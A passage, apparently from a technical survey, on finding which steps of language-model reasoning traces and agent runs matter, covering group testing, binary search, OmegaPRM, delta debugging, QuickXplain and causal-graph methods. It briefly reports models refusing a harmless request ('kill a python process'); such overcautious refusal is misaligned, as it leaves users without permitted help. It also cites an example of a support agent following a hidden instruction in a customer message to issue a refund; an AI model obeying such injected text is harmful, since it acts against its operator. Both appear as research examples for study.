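| About 2%, as in Du and colleagues' resampling | 3 | 19 | 21 |
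| 6.4%, the share of Zhao and colleagues' scores above 0.3 | 9 | 46 | 52 |
| 8.9%, the highest share in Zhai and colleagues' deletions | 13 | 60 | 67 |
| 25% | 36 | 114 | 125 |

If a quarter of the steps matter, there are so many possible sets of important steps that even a perfect search gains little:

$$\log_2\binom{144}{36} \approx 113.1.$$

No method can guarantee the right answer with fewer than 114 tests, so pooling saves at most 30 of the 144, or about a fifth. Hwang's method can need 125 tests, which is 13% fewer than 144, and they must run one after another.

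A quarter is a realistic figure for some purposes. It falls in the range of the core sets, although an auditor who needs only one of several sufficient sets has an easier problem than the one the counting bound applies to. It is also close to what Basu and Chakraborty found for invented reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models, between 28% and 35% of the sentences were necessary on these reviews, compared with between 3% and 18% on reviews with a single cue. When the evidence conflicts, removing one consideration can change the answer. Pooling may therefore work poorly for decisions that require weighing many facts against each other, though these figures come from the same scoring method as the doubtful ones.

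Short traces leave few tests to save, however few of their steps matter, because testing eight sentences individually takes only eight tests. Basu and Chakraborty report reply lengths for six models, and the average was between 3 and 17 sentences, depending on the model and task.

Pooling helps most on a long mathematics trace when the auditor wants only the steps with large effects. At the shares of such steps that Du and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues measured, an adaptive search would need about a seventh to a third as many tests as testing each step individually. If the auditor wants every step with any effect, k could exceed half the trace in a model like Kimi-K2.6, and individual testing would be best.

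The numbers look even more favourable when a step is deleted and the model is then forced to answer, since often fewer than one step in a hundred changes the answer when deleted alone. But this sparsity is partly misleading, because other steps can substitute for the deleted one. In the ten-step trace, k is zero, yet deleting all ten steps together changes the answer.

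## Binary search along the order of the trace

Deleting single steps from the ten-step trace finds nothing, because when either calculation is deleted, the other still produces the answer. An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping only the beginning of the trace and looking for the point where the outcome becomes settled. In this trace, forced answers are wrong after two steps and right after three, so the outcome is settled at step 3.

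Repeated halving finds the turning point in four tests. The auditor cuts the trace after step 5, where the answer is right, then after step 2, where it is wrong, and then after steps 4 and 3, where it is right, so the turning point is step 3. The search returns only this step, so it doesn't show that steps 1 and 2 matter too. But it needs few tests, at most eight for a trace of 144 steps.

### OmegaPRM's search for the first error

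This search entered research on reasoning traces as a way to make training data. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training one takes many solutions with labels that show where each first goes wrong. Human experts are an expensive source of such labels, and earlier automated methods ran rollouts from every step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that finds the first error in a wrong solution by halving:

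1. Cut the solution in the middle.
2. Run eight rollouts from the cut and count how many reach the correct answer.
3. If at least one does, treat everything before the cut as correct and search the second half. If none does, search the first half.
4. Repeat until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step.

In the paper's worked example, a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeed after step 7, so the first error is in step 7.

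Testing every step of a solution with M steps takes 8M rollouts, while halving takes about 8 log₂ M. For 144 steps, that is 1,152 rollouts compared with at most 64. Luo and colleagues report a larger gain in practice, with OmegaPRM producing 75 times as many labelled examples as the step-by-step method on the same computing budget (15 million compared with 200,000). Halving can't explain most of this gain, because they divide each solution into about 16 pieces, so it reduces the number of estimates only from 16 to four. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them, so one question can supply many examples.

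The rule in step 3 assumes that a correct beginning always produces at least one success and a flawed beginning never does, but eight rollouts guarantee neither. If the model succeeds 10% of the time from a correct beginning, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time, and the search discards the half that contains the error. If the model recovers from an error 10% of the time, at least one rollout succeeds 57% of the time, and the search moves past the error. Luo and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out questions that are too easy or too hard for the model. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that such mistakes are inevitable and depend on the model that writes the rollouts, and proposes correcting the labels afterwards.

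Training can tolerate some of these mistakes. Adding a reward model trained on OmegaPRM's labels to a vote among 64 Gemini Pro answers per problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 67.2% to 69.4%. That suggests the labels are useful on average, but an auditor needs the label to be right on a particular trace.

Later researchers have kept the search and adjusted its details. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, choose the first cut based on the question's difficulty. In their example, this finds an error at step 3 with two estimates instead of three. *ReARTeR* (2025) applies OmegaPRM's search to a system that retrieves information while it reasons, and labels a step as good only if more than half of the rollouts succeed.

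OmegaPRM requires the correct answer, but an auditor can compare the rollouts with the trace's own answer instead. The auditor then searches for the point where that answer becomes likely, whether or not it is correct.

### Judging an agent run

The same search can find the step where an AI agent went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. They tested three ways for a language model to find the decisive mistake:

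- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees.
- Binary search: the model says which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on the runs of a hand-built system, with logs of 5 to 130 steps. The combined method first uses the whole log to identify the responsible agent, then checks only that agent's steps.

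| Method | Correct step | Correct agent | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 4.2% | 12.0% | – |
| All at once | 4.4% | 57.0% | 17,106 |
| Binary search | 6.9% | 44.0% | 34,659 |
| Step by step | 7.9% | 36.0% | 87,720 |
| Combined | 12.3% | 57.0% | 149,177 |

Binary search uses about twice as many tokens as a single reading of the log, because the model reads the whole log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on. Step-by-step judging uses even more, because the model rereads everything so far at each step. None of the three methods was accurate enough to rely on, and on logs of 93 to 130 steps they almost never found the right step.

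Newer models do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three methods with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on all 184 runs. Binary search found the right step in 31.5% to 37.5% of them, up from about 16% for GPT-4o on the same mixture of runs. Step-by-step judging found it in 22% to 27%, and a single reading in 15% to 18%. Binary search lost its advantage on 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers deliberately insert errors. It scored 64% to 70%, and the other two methods scored 66% to 72%. The paper's own method, which first maps how each step uses earlier ones, reached 49% to 53% on the original benchmark and 76% to 80% on the newer one.

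None of these methods intervenes on the run. OmegaPRM chooses which half to search by running the model again, while a judge chooses the half that looks worse. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive mistake causally, as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. But their three annotators identified these mistakes by reading the logs, so the accuracy figures measure how often a model agrees with human readers. The annotators were unsure of 15% to 30% of their initial labels.

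*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that receives a customer message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A judge could easily blame the step that issues the refund, even though that step only carries out the decision made one step earlier.

Shah's program tests each step by having the agent choose again at that step and then complete the run. Redoing the order lookup also means redoing the later refund decision, so the harmless lookup appears to affect the outcome. Shah therefore blames the latest step with a clear effect, which is the last point where choosing again could still save the run. If the failure depends on a single decision, choosing again can help at every step up to it and at none after it, so binary search could find it. Shah tests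 every step rather than using binary search, and has checked the rule for assigning blame only on an artificial three-step process with a known cause.

### Trimming correct traces

Binary search can also show how much of a successful trace the model could have left out. In *ThoughtFold*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use it to train models to reason more briefly. They start with a trace that has a correct answer and search for the shortest beginning from which the model can still answer correctly. At each cut, they end the reasoning, sample four continuations, and accept the cut if at least three are correct. For 144 steps, this takes at most eight cuts and 32 short continuations, whereas Zhai and colleagues' truncation study forced an answer after every step.

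A second search removes steps from inside the shortened trace. Liu and colleagues rank the steps by how much the model attends to them when it writes the answer, then use binary search to find how many of the top-ranked steps the model needs. If the top half is enough, they try the top quarter, and otherwise the top three quarters. This search follows the ranking instead of the order of the trace, so it can remove scattered steps. It can't find a smaller set that leaves out a highly ranked step but keeps lower-ranked ones, since that would require splitting arbitrary sets.

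The training teaches the model to prefer the shorter traces that worked and avoid those that were cut too far. It reduced the average output of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B across five test sets by 56%, while accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.4%. Adding the second search modestly reduced Qwen3-8B's tokens per answer, from 6,628 to 5,874, with almost the same accuracy.

These results show that the searches find useful training examples, but their acceptance rule, the same three-out-of-four rule that Bulut first used, is lenient for an audit. One false pass makes the search discard steps that the model needed.

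### When the outcome changes more than once

Let f(t) be the share of rollouts that reach a given answer when the model continues from the first t steps. When an auditor searches for the step that ruined a solution, halving assumes that f crosses a threshold θ only once, at some step τ:

$$f(t) \ge \theta \text{ for } t < \tau, \qquad f(t) < \theta \text{ for } t \ge \tau.$$

A rollout measures whether the model can still reach the right answer from a given point in the trace. Because the model can correct earlier errors, a rollout can succeed even when the trace up to that point contains one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which is about reward models, instead counts the beginning of a trace as wrong if it contains any logical error, so every longer beginning is also wrong by definition.

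Suppose a model makes an error at step 3 of a 16-step trace, corrects it at step 10, makes another error at step 13 and gives a wrong answer. Its chance of success might look like this:

| Opening steps kept | 0–2 | 3–9 | 10–12 | 13–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that reach the correct answer | 80% | 20% | 80% | 10% |

An auditor with a threshold of 50% and perfect estimates first cuts the trace after step 8, where only 20% of rollouts succeed. The search therefore moves to the first half, and further cuts after steps 4, 2 and 3 lead it to step 3. Step 3 is a real error, but the model later corrected it, and the search never tests the second error, which caused the wrong answer. If the model had corrected the first error at step 8 instead of step 10, 80% of rollouts from the first cut would have succeeded, and the search would have ended at step 13. The result depends on whether the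 correction comes before the first cut, not on which error matters more.

OmegaPRM's rule does even worse on this curve, because a single success in eight rollouts counts as proof that there is no error yet. It would find step 13 only about 15% of the time and step 3 less than 1% of the time. About two thirds of the time, it would stop at a step after 13.

If f starts above a fixed threshold and ends below it, and the estimates are accurate, the search always ends at a step where f crosses the threshold. Each halving keeps a stretch with one end above the threshold and one below, so f must cross it somewhere in between. But f may fall gradually. If the chance of success falls by half a percentage point at each of 100 steps, a search with a 50% threshold returns the step where the chance passes 50%, although that step matters no more than its neighbours.

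Sometimes both ends of the trace are above a 50% threshold, so the search has no crossing to aim for. This was true of Ko and colleagues' trace with two sharp falls and a recovery, and of most of the thinking traces that Du and colleagues tested.

### Searching with unreliable results

Ordinary halving can't recover from a wrong test result, even when the outcome changes only once along the trace. Noisy binary search can, because it keeps every step as a candidate and updates each step's probability after every test.

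Suppose the turning point is equally likely to be any of eight steps, and each test is right 90% of the time. A test after step 4 indicates that the turning point is among steps 1 to 4. Noisy search raises the probability of each of those steps from 12.5% to 22.5% and lowers the probability of each of steps 5 to 8 to 2.5%, whereas ordinary halving would discard steps 5 to 8. It makes the next cut where the total probabilities on the two sides are closest to equal. If later results contradict the first one, steps 5 to 8 become more likely again.

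This search needs at least about log₂ n / (1 − h(ρ)) tests to give a reliable answer, where ρ is the share of wrong results and h is the function used earlier for noisy group tests. With 144 steps and 10% of results wrong, it needs about 14 tests. At 42 rollouts per test, that is about 590 rollouts, compared with about 860 for the eight highly reliable tests that ordinary halving requires. Fourteen tests is a theoretical minimum, so a real search would save somewhat less.

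The search can go further and choose a new cut after every single rollout. Merck (2025), in *Locating Reasoning Errors with Active Sampling*, does this with a change-point model, which describes a sequence as one stable level followed by another:

$$P(\text{correct at } t) = \begin{cases} p_1 & \text{if } t < \tau, \\ p_2 & \text{if } t \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

Merck starts by treating every sentence as equally likely to be the change-point τ. It also assumes at first that p₁, the chance of success before the error, is around 50%, and that p₂, the chance after it, is around 5%. With exactly those values, one correct rollout from a given sentence multiplies the odds that the error comes later by 10, and one incorrect rollout multiplies the odds that it has already happened by 1.9. After each rollout, the program updates the probabilities and samples next from the sentence expected to reduce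 its uncertainty the most.

At those values, each rollout gives about 0.2 bits, so finding one sentence among 144 takes at least about 35 rollouts. Merck used 100 rollouts for a whole trace, whereas Bogdan and colleagues used 100 for each sentence, so Merck estimates that the method needs about 100 times fewer rollouts.

Merck tried the method on Bogdan and colleagues' ten incorrect traces. In the clearest case, a model was counting how often the digit 4 appears and had reached the numbers from 481 to 488. It wrote that their last digits run from 1 to 8, "so 4 doesn't appear in the units place". The search identified this sentence as the change-point. But Merck had developed the method on this trace, and reports that some other detections were less convincing. The program also had no way to report that a trace contained no change-point. So although the 100-fold reduction in rollouts was measured,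 it isn't clear how often the search finds the right sentence.

A single change-point can't capture repeated errors and corrections, as Merck acknowledges. Du and colleagues' jump method allows several changes of level, but it uses 50 rollouts at every step. An auditor could combine the two approaches by first testing evenly spaced points, then halving only the stretches whose ends have different estimates. In the 16-step example, cuts at the start and after steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 identify three such stretches. Two more cuts in each find the two errors and the correction, for a total of 11 estimates instead of 17. This still misses an error that the model corrects before the next cut. Closer spacing reduces that risk but requires more rollouts.

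### Cutting after the model has committed to an answer

A trace may also continue after its outcome is settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* examines this by estimating the model's answer as it writes, using the logit lens, a technique that converts a network's internal activity into predictions of the next word. The paper treats the model as committed once the probability of the correct answer passes 30%, and looks for later steps where that probability barely changes.

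They then tested whether the model was ready to answer at those points. In each of 2,088 traces, they cut the text at such a step and made the model answer. For comparison, they also cut each trace a step or two away and at a random step. Because all three cuts come from the same trace, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result.

Accuracy after the chosen cut was 7.8 percentage points higher than after the random cut, but only 2.8 points higher than after the neighbouring one. The comparison with random cuts probably exaggerates the effect, because the chosen cut was at the step where the internal probability of the answer was highest, while a random cut may fall before the model has worked the answer out. The neighbouring cut is a fairer control, but it often falls in the same settled part of the trace, where a large difference would be surprising.

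The result also depends on the task. Compared with the neighbouring cut, accuracy was about 8 points higher on logical deduction and on tracking shuffled objects, but almost unchanged on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers suggest that on such problems the model is still computing the answer at the chosen step. So an auditor can't assume the rest of a mathematical trace is padding just because the internal signal has levelled off.

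Large jumps in the same signal may better indicate where the outcome changes. In 73 traces, the researchers compared cuts just before and just after the largest jump. Accuracy was 13.7 points higher after the cut that followed the jump than at a neighbouring step. After the cut that preceded the jump, it was 2.7 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that the text around a jump often contains what the model needs to settle on its answer, so an auditor could make the first cuts on either side of it.

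## Removing steps in groups to find a minimal set that keeps the answer

A search along the order of the trace finds where the outcome becomes settled, but not which of the earlier steps the model needed. To find those steps, an auditor can look for a small set that still leads the model to the answer when the rest of the trace is removed. Such a set is sufficient, and it is minimal if no step can be dropped from it without losing the answer.

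Finding one such set is a different goal from labelling every step. Single-step deletion finds nothing in the ten-step trace because it puts each step back before deleting the next. If the auditor leaves deleted steps out instead, steps 1 to 3 can be removed because the second calculation remains. Deleting step 4, 5 or 6 then changes the answer, so the auditor keeps those three and removes steps 7 to 10. After ten tests, steps 4 to 6 remain, forming one complete calculation.

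Each test keeps some steps, deletes the others and makes the model answer immediately, as in Nikankin and colleagues' sufficiency measure. The model either still gives its original answer or does not.

### Delta debugging

The best-known method for deleting in groups, delta debugging, comes from software testing. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, use it to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash. An earlier version of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, describes an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. Delta debugging reduced the page to a single line in 57 tests.

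Applied to a trace, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Split the current set of steps, at first the whole trace, into two parts of about equal size.
2. Keep each part alone. If the answer survives, that part becomes the current set. Go back to line 1.
3. If no part is enough, remove one part at a time and keep the rest, which is called the part's complement. If the answer survives, the complement becomes the current set. Go back to line 2 with the parts that are left.
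4. If that fails for every part, split the current set into twice as many parts and go back to line 2.
5. Stop when every part is a single step and the answer needs all of them.

Take a 16-step trace in which the answer survives only if steps 6 and 11 are both present. The auditor never repeats a test.

| Tests | Steps kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–8, then 9–16 | Lost both times |
| 3–6 | Each quarter alone | Lost every time |
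| 7 | 5–16 | Survives, so steps 1–4 go |
| 8 | 5–8 and 13–16 | Lost |
| 9 | 5–12 | Survives, so steps 13–16 go |
| 10–13 | 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 and 11–12, each alone | Lost every time |
| 14 | 7–12 | Lost |
| 15 | 5–6 and 9–12 | Survives, so steps 7–8 go |
| 16 | 5–6 and 11–12 | Survives, so steps 9–10 go |
| 17–20 | 5, 6, 11 and 12, each alone | Lost every time |
| 21 | 6, 11 and 12 | Survives, so step 5 goes |
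| 22 | 6 and 12 | Lost |
| 23 | 6 and 11 | Survives, so step 12 goes |

The search finds the right two steps, but it takes 23 tests, while deleting the steps one at a time would have taken 16. Fourteen of the 23 tests keep a single part, and none can succeed because steps 6 and 11 are never in the same part. If the needed steps were 5 and 6, the search would narrow to the first half, then to the second half of that, and finish in six tests.

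Zeller proves that the search takes at most 2 log₂ n tests for n steps in the best case, where a single step decides the answer and every set containing that step keeps the answer. For a trace of 144 steps, that is at most 16 tests, rounding up at each halving. The worst case is n² + 3n tests, or 21,168 for the same trace. Zeller considers anything close to the worst case unlikely in practice.

### Deleting one at a time, and QuickXplain

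If the auditor can assume that the test is monotone, 12 of the 23 tests are unnecessary, which leaves 11. Monotone here means that if a set of steps doesn't keep the answer, no subset of it will either. Once steps 1–8 fail, for example, the auditor knows that steps 1–4 and steps 5–8 will fail too.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004 to explain why a set of requirements can't all be met, builds this assumption into the search. It splits the trace in half, keeps the first half in place, and finds which steps of the second half the answer also needs. It then keeps only those steps in place and finds which steps of the first half the answer needs alongside them. It repeats this within each half, skipping a group whenever the steps already in place are enough. In the example, it narrows the second half to step 11 in five tests, then the first half to step 6 in six more.

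| Method | Tests if steps 6 and 11 are needed | Tests if steps 5 and 6 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting one at a time | 16 | 16 |
| Delta debugging | 23 | 6 |
| Delta debugging, complements only | 17 | 7 |
| QuickXplain | 11 | 6 |
| Repeated binary splitting | 10 | 11 |

The table includes repeated binary splitting because finding the minimal set is ordinary group testing when a trace has only one. In that case, removing a pool of steps changes the answer exactly when the pool contains a needed step. When a trace has more than one minimal set, binary splitting can reach a pool whose removal changes the answer even though removing any single step in it does not. The other methods still return a set that keeps the answer.

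If QuickXplain returns k steps, it needs at most roughly

$$2k\log_2\frac{n}{k} + 2k$$

tests. With five needed steps out of 144, that is about 58. The bound reaches n, the number of tests for deleting one at a time, when k is one eighth of n, or 18 steps out of 144. The core sets that Nikankin and colleagues found were above that limit on average. An auditor who expects sets of that size has no guarantee of saving anything with QuickXplain, although it may still do well if the needed steps sit close together.

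Deleting steps one at a time is simple, the number of tests is known in advance, and under monotonicity a single pass gives a minimal set. Without monotonicity, a step that was needed earlier may become removable after other steps are deleted, so the auditor has to repeat the pass until no more steps can be removed. That takes up to n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 10,440 for 144 steps.

A sentence that states the answer is a sufficient set by itself. This is the easiest case for all the group methods but also the least useful, so the auditor has to remove such sentences before the search starts, as Nikankin and colleagues did.

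### What the result guarantees

Delta debugging guarantees that no single remaining step can be dropped without losing the answer. Zeller calls this property 1-minimality, and it holds even if the test isn't monotone, meaning that adding steps to a set that keeps the answer can sometimes lose it. 1-minimality is weaker than two other properties an auditor might want. A set is a local minimum if no smaller set inside it keeps the answer, and checking this for a set of k steps takes up to 2^k − 2 tests, or 30 for five steps. A set is a global minimum if no smaller set anywhere in the trace keeps the answer, and finding one from tests alone can require trying nearly every subset of the trace.

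With a monotone test, a 1-minimal set is also a local minimum. If some smaller set inside it kept the answer, the auditor could add the missing steps back until only one was absent, and the set would still keep the answer. But the search has already tried removing each step on its own, and each removal lost the answer.

The coin story shows how this fails when the test isn't monotone. The coin starts heads up, and in the trace's three steps, Ann, Ben and Cat each turn it once. The model answers "tails". Deleting any one step leaves two turns and changes the answer to "heads", so the full trace is 1-minimal, and an auditor deleting one step at a time would keep all three. But any one step alone also gives "tails". Delta debugging also tests parts alone, so it returns a single turn. That turn is sufficient, but it poorly explains how the model got its answer from three turns.

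A local minimum needn't be the smallest set or the only one. In the ten-step trace, deleting steps from first to last returns the second calculation, and deleting from last to first returns the first. The Mozilla page contained several similar menus, but delta debugging returned a line with just one of them. Zeller suggests searching the remainder again for other causes. After finding steps 4 to 6 in the ten-step trace, an auditor could set them aside, search the rest and find steps 1 to 3. This only finds sets that don't overlap. If two calculations shared an opening step, the second search would miss one of them because the shared step would already have been removed.

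The guarantee can also take up most of the tests in the search. In one case, delta debugging reduced a million-character input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then ran more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. The current set of steps keeps the answer throughout the search, so an auditor who can run only a limited number of tests can stop early and accept a sufficient set that is small but not minimal.

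A reduced input may also fail for a different reason from the original. Zeller first counted any crash of the text formatter nroff as a success, and one input of 1,000 characters shrank to just a few. When the test required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, more than 50 characters remained. Similarly, a model given a shortened trace may produce the same answer by chance or by working it out afresh from the question. The auditor could also require a further match, such as the same intermediate result, but more steps will usually remain under a stricter test.

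Wrongly concluding that the answer survived does more damage than wrongly concluding that it was lost. The first error makes the search permanently discard a needed step, while the second may leave an unnecessary step in the final set. Zeller's algorithm also allows an "unresolved" result, after which it does not shrink the set. An auditor can mark a test as unresolved when the share of runs that give the original answer falls between two thresholds.

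### Using a causal graph to rule out steps untested

In plain group testing, each test gives information only about the items in the pool. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging* (Fariha, Nath and Meliou, 2020) describes AID, a method that gets more information from each test of a program. AID looks for the causes of failures that occur only on some runs, such as crashes that depend on timing. It starts with a list of events that happened in every failed run and in no successful one. If one event always comes before another, it may have caused the later one, so AID draws an arrow from the earlier to the later. The resulting graph contains every true causal link between the listed events, along with many false ones.

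AID then intervenes on a group of events, forcing each to go as it does in a successful run. For example, it can lock a variable so that two parts of the program can't use it at once. If the program still fails, AID clears the whole group. It also checks the events that it didn't touch:

- If the program fails without one of these events, the failure doesn't need that event.
- If the event happens and the program doesn't fail, the event can't be a link in the chain that AID is looking for.

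In either case, AID drops the event. It never applies these rules to events before the ones it changed, because the change may have hidden an earlier event's effect.

In the paper's worked example with 11 events, AID intervenes on event 3. The program still fails, but event 10 no longer happens, so one run rules out both as causes. Where the graph forks, AID assumes that only one branch leads to the failure, so if the program still fails with a whole branch switched off, AID discards that branch. The example takes eight interventions instead of 11.

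The table gives the results for six real applications, the last three of them internal to Microsoft.

| Application | Candidate events | Events that mattered | Interventions by AID | Plain group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| BuildAndTest | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
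| HealthTelemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

AID used about half as many interventions in total as group testing, 89 compared with 176. This overstates the saving, because AID's figures are what it actually needed and group testing's are upper limits. A fairer comparison comes from thousands of artificial programs with known causes, where AID needed at most 52 interventions and group testing needed up to 217. Part of that gap comes from testing events in causal order. A version of AID that did this without ruling out untouched events still beat group testing, which picks its pools at random, because the events that matter tend to lie close together in the graph.

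### What could play the part of the graph in a trace

If the order of the steps is used as a substitute, the graph is a chain with no forks, because a trace is a single line of text. Fariha and colleagues show that on a chain, their method must choose among as many possible solutions as group testing does. It can then need fewer tests than group testing only by observing the steps that the auditor didn't touch.

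Resampling lets the auditor see which later steps the model writes again, whereas deletion with a forced answer keeps all the other steps as fixed text. If the model rewrites the trace from step 6 onwards and reaches the same answer without writing anything like the old step 9, the answer doesn't strictly need step 9. One set of rollouts could rule out several later steps this way. However, the auditor would have to match old and new sentences by meaning, which is error-prone. The auditor would also again be testing whether each step is necessary, so two interchangeable steps would both be ruled out.

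The auditor would need evidence about which steps use which to build a graph with forks. Blocking attention to one sentence at a time gives such a graph, and Deng and colleagues have a model draw one for agent runs. The graph could show that the two calculations in the ten-step trace are separate branches, which would let the auditor remove a whole calculation in one test.

AID's rules for ruling out events aren't safe to use here, though. A cause always comes before its effect, so AID's graph never lacks a true link. A map based on attention may lack one, and the auditor might then rule out a step whose effect an earlier intervention had hidden. AID also assumes a single root cause and a single path from it to the failure. In the ten-step trace, removing either calculation alone leaves the answer unchanged, so AID would rule out both.

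### Shortening prompts, skill descriptions and refused requests

In 2026, three groups applied delta debugging to language models, but they all shortened the text that users or developers give to a model, not a reasoning trace. Their results therefore show how the search behaves with a language model as the test, but not how many reasoning steps a model needs.

In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) searched for text they could remove from a few-shot prompt, which shows a model examples of a task before asking it to do a new one. Their 1,749-character example showed how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They counted a reduction as successful only if the model gave the same formulas as before on two new requests, and did so again when they repeated the test. Across six models and two levels of randomness, the search removed an average of 65%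 of the characters (range 38% to 87%).

The text that remained depended on the model. In runs without random sampling, Llama-3.3-70B needed about 29 tokens of the example and Mistral-Small-24B needed about 153. The version that Qwen-2.5-32B needed in those runs didn't help any of the other five models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a minimal set for one model will suffice for another.

Repeating each test once didn't remove all the noise either. Alfageeh and colleagues ran each of the six models ten more times on its own shortened prompt. Only four models matched the original output every time without random sampling, and only three did with it.

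*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens the descriptions that a coding agent reads to decide whether to load a skill, which is a package of instructions. It splits each description into clauses and searches for a minimal set with which a model still picks the right skill from a list that includes similar ones. It also rewords the remaining clauses. Together, these steps cut descriptions by 48% on average across 600 skills. The whole process, including work on the skills' main text, took about 20 to 40 model calls per skill.

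They assume a monotone test and put the number of tests at O(n log n), which is lower than Zeller's quadratic worst case. But monotonicity alone doesn't guarantee O(n log n). If needed and unneeded clauses alternate, the standard algorithm retries the needed ones after every removal, and the number of tests still grows with the square of n.

Gao and colleagues had the agent choose from a list as a quicker substitute for testing whether it would load the skill in use, which they checked afterwards. Of the 536 skills that the agent loaded with their original descriptions, 252 still worked with the shortened ones, 245 worked once the researchers restored some of the deleted clauses, and 39 needed the original description back. Relying on the list test had therefore led to too much deletion in just over half the cases. Forced answers are a similar substitute for full rollouts, so an auditor could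 search with forced answers, confirm the result with full rollouts, and put steps back if it fails.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) searches for the words that make a model refuse a harmless request. One model refused to explain how to "kill a python process", and the search reduced the request to the word "kill". The search tests only complements, first removing whole sentences and then words. It took an average of 10.6 model calls per request on a test set where requests average 8.5 words, and 17.7 calls on another where they average 18.4 words. Deleting one word at a time would take about one call per word, so removing words in groups saved few or no calls on inputs this short.

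Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the fragment they found in each request was the whole cause of the refusal. They had a model reword only that fragment. This ended the refusal for 86% of requests in the set with shorter requests, but only 52% in the set with longer ones. They attribute the remaining refusals to other trigger words, which the search did not report because it stops at the first fragment that is enough by itself to cause a refusal.

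## How steps interact, and how pooled tests then mislead

If a prompt contains two trigger words and either is enough to cause a refusal, rewording only one of them won't prevent the refusal. Reasoning steps can combine in this way and in others, and a pooled test that handles one kind of combination correctly can completely miss another.

### Four kinds of interaction

Take two steps of a trace and leave the rest in place. The two steps might be:

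- substitutes, such as a calculation that gives 48 and a second method that also gives 48
- steps that the answer needs jointly, such as the price of the apples and the price of the pears when the question asks for the total
- an error and its correction, such as a line that miscopies 15 as 16 and a later line that points out the mistake.

The table shows what happens to the original answer when the auditor deletes steps and makes the model answer immediately, assuming the model can't fill a gap by itself.

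| Steps deleted | Substitutes | Needed jointly | Error, then correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| First only | Survives | Changes | Survives |
| Second only | Survives | Changes | Changes |
| Both | Changes | Changes | Survives |

Jointly needed steps cause no trouble when the auditor deletes pools, because the answer changes exactly when the pool contains at least one of them. This is the rule Aldridge and colleagues give for standard group testing. These steps do cause trouble when the auditor keeps only a pool and deletes everything else, because the answer then stays the same only if the pool contains both prices. In the delta debugging example, the 14 tests that kept a single part failed for this reason.

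Substitutes have the opposite effect:

| | Auditor deletes the pool | Auditor keeps only the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Answer changes only if the pool has both | Answer survives if the pool has either |
| Needed jointly | Answer changes if the pool has either | Answer survives only if the pool has both |

Ordinary group testing works in the two cells marked "either". A real trace can contain both kinds of pair, so neither deleting pools nor keeping them is always safe.

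An error and its correction are harder to handle because the test isn't monotone. Deleting only the correction changes the answer, since the miscopied 16 is still there. Deleting both lines removes the error too, so the pool tests negative and the auditor wrongly clears the correction.

Corrections often come soon after the error, so unbroken stretches of text make poor pools. If an auditor cuts 144 steps into nine stretches of 16, two neighbouring steps land in the same stretch 94% of the time, compared with 10% for random pools of 16. Even with random pools, the two steps share at least one pool about 28% of the time in the three-shuffle design described earlier, and one negative result is enough to clear the correction.

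The fourth kind of interaction appears when the model can keep writing after the change:

| Step | Model writes its content again | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | – | Survives |
| Removed | Yes | Survives |
| Removed | No | Changes |

The new copy substitutes for the removed step but isn't in the original trace, so no pool of original steps, however large, can include it.

### Measuring the interaction between two steps

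An auditor who suspects a particular pair can check it with four measurements. Let p₁₁ be the share of runs that give the original answer with both steps in place, p₀₁ the share with the first deleted, p₁₀ the share with the second deleted, and p₀₀ the share with both deleted. The interaction is

$$I = p_{11} - p_{01} - p_{10} + p_{00}.$$

The interaction I is zero if the two effects add up. Suppose the share is 90% whenever the answer survives and 10% whenever it changes. Then I is −0.8 for substitutes and 0.8 for jointly needed steps. It is also 0.8 for an error and its correction, so the auditor needs p₀₀ to distinguish the last two cases. p₀₀ is 10% for jointly needed steps and 90% for an error and its correction. With 100 rollouts per measurement, the standard error of I is about 0.06, twice that of a single share.

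The apparent size of an effect also depends on whether it is measured in probability or in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) studies models that return a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. In one example, the input contains two redundant cues. Removing one lowers the log-odds of the answer from 4.5 to 2.8, but the probability falls only from 98.9% to 94.3%.

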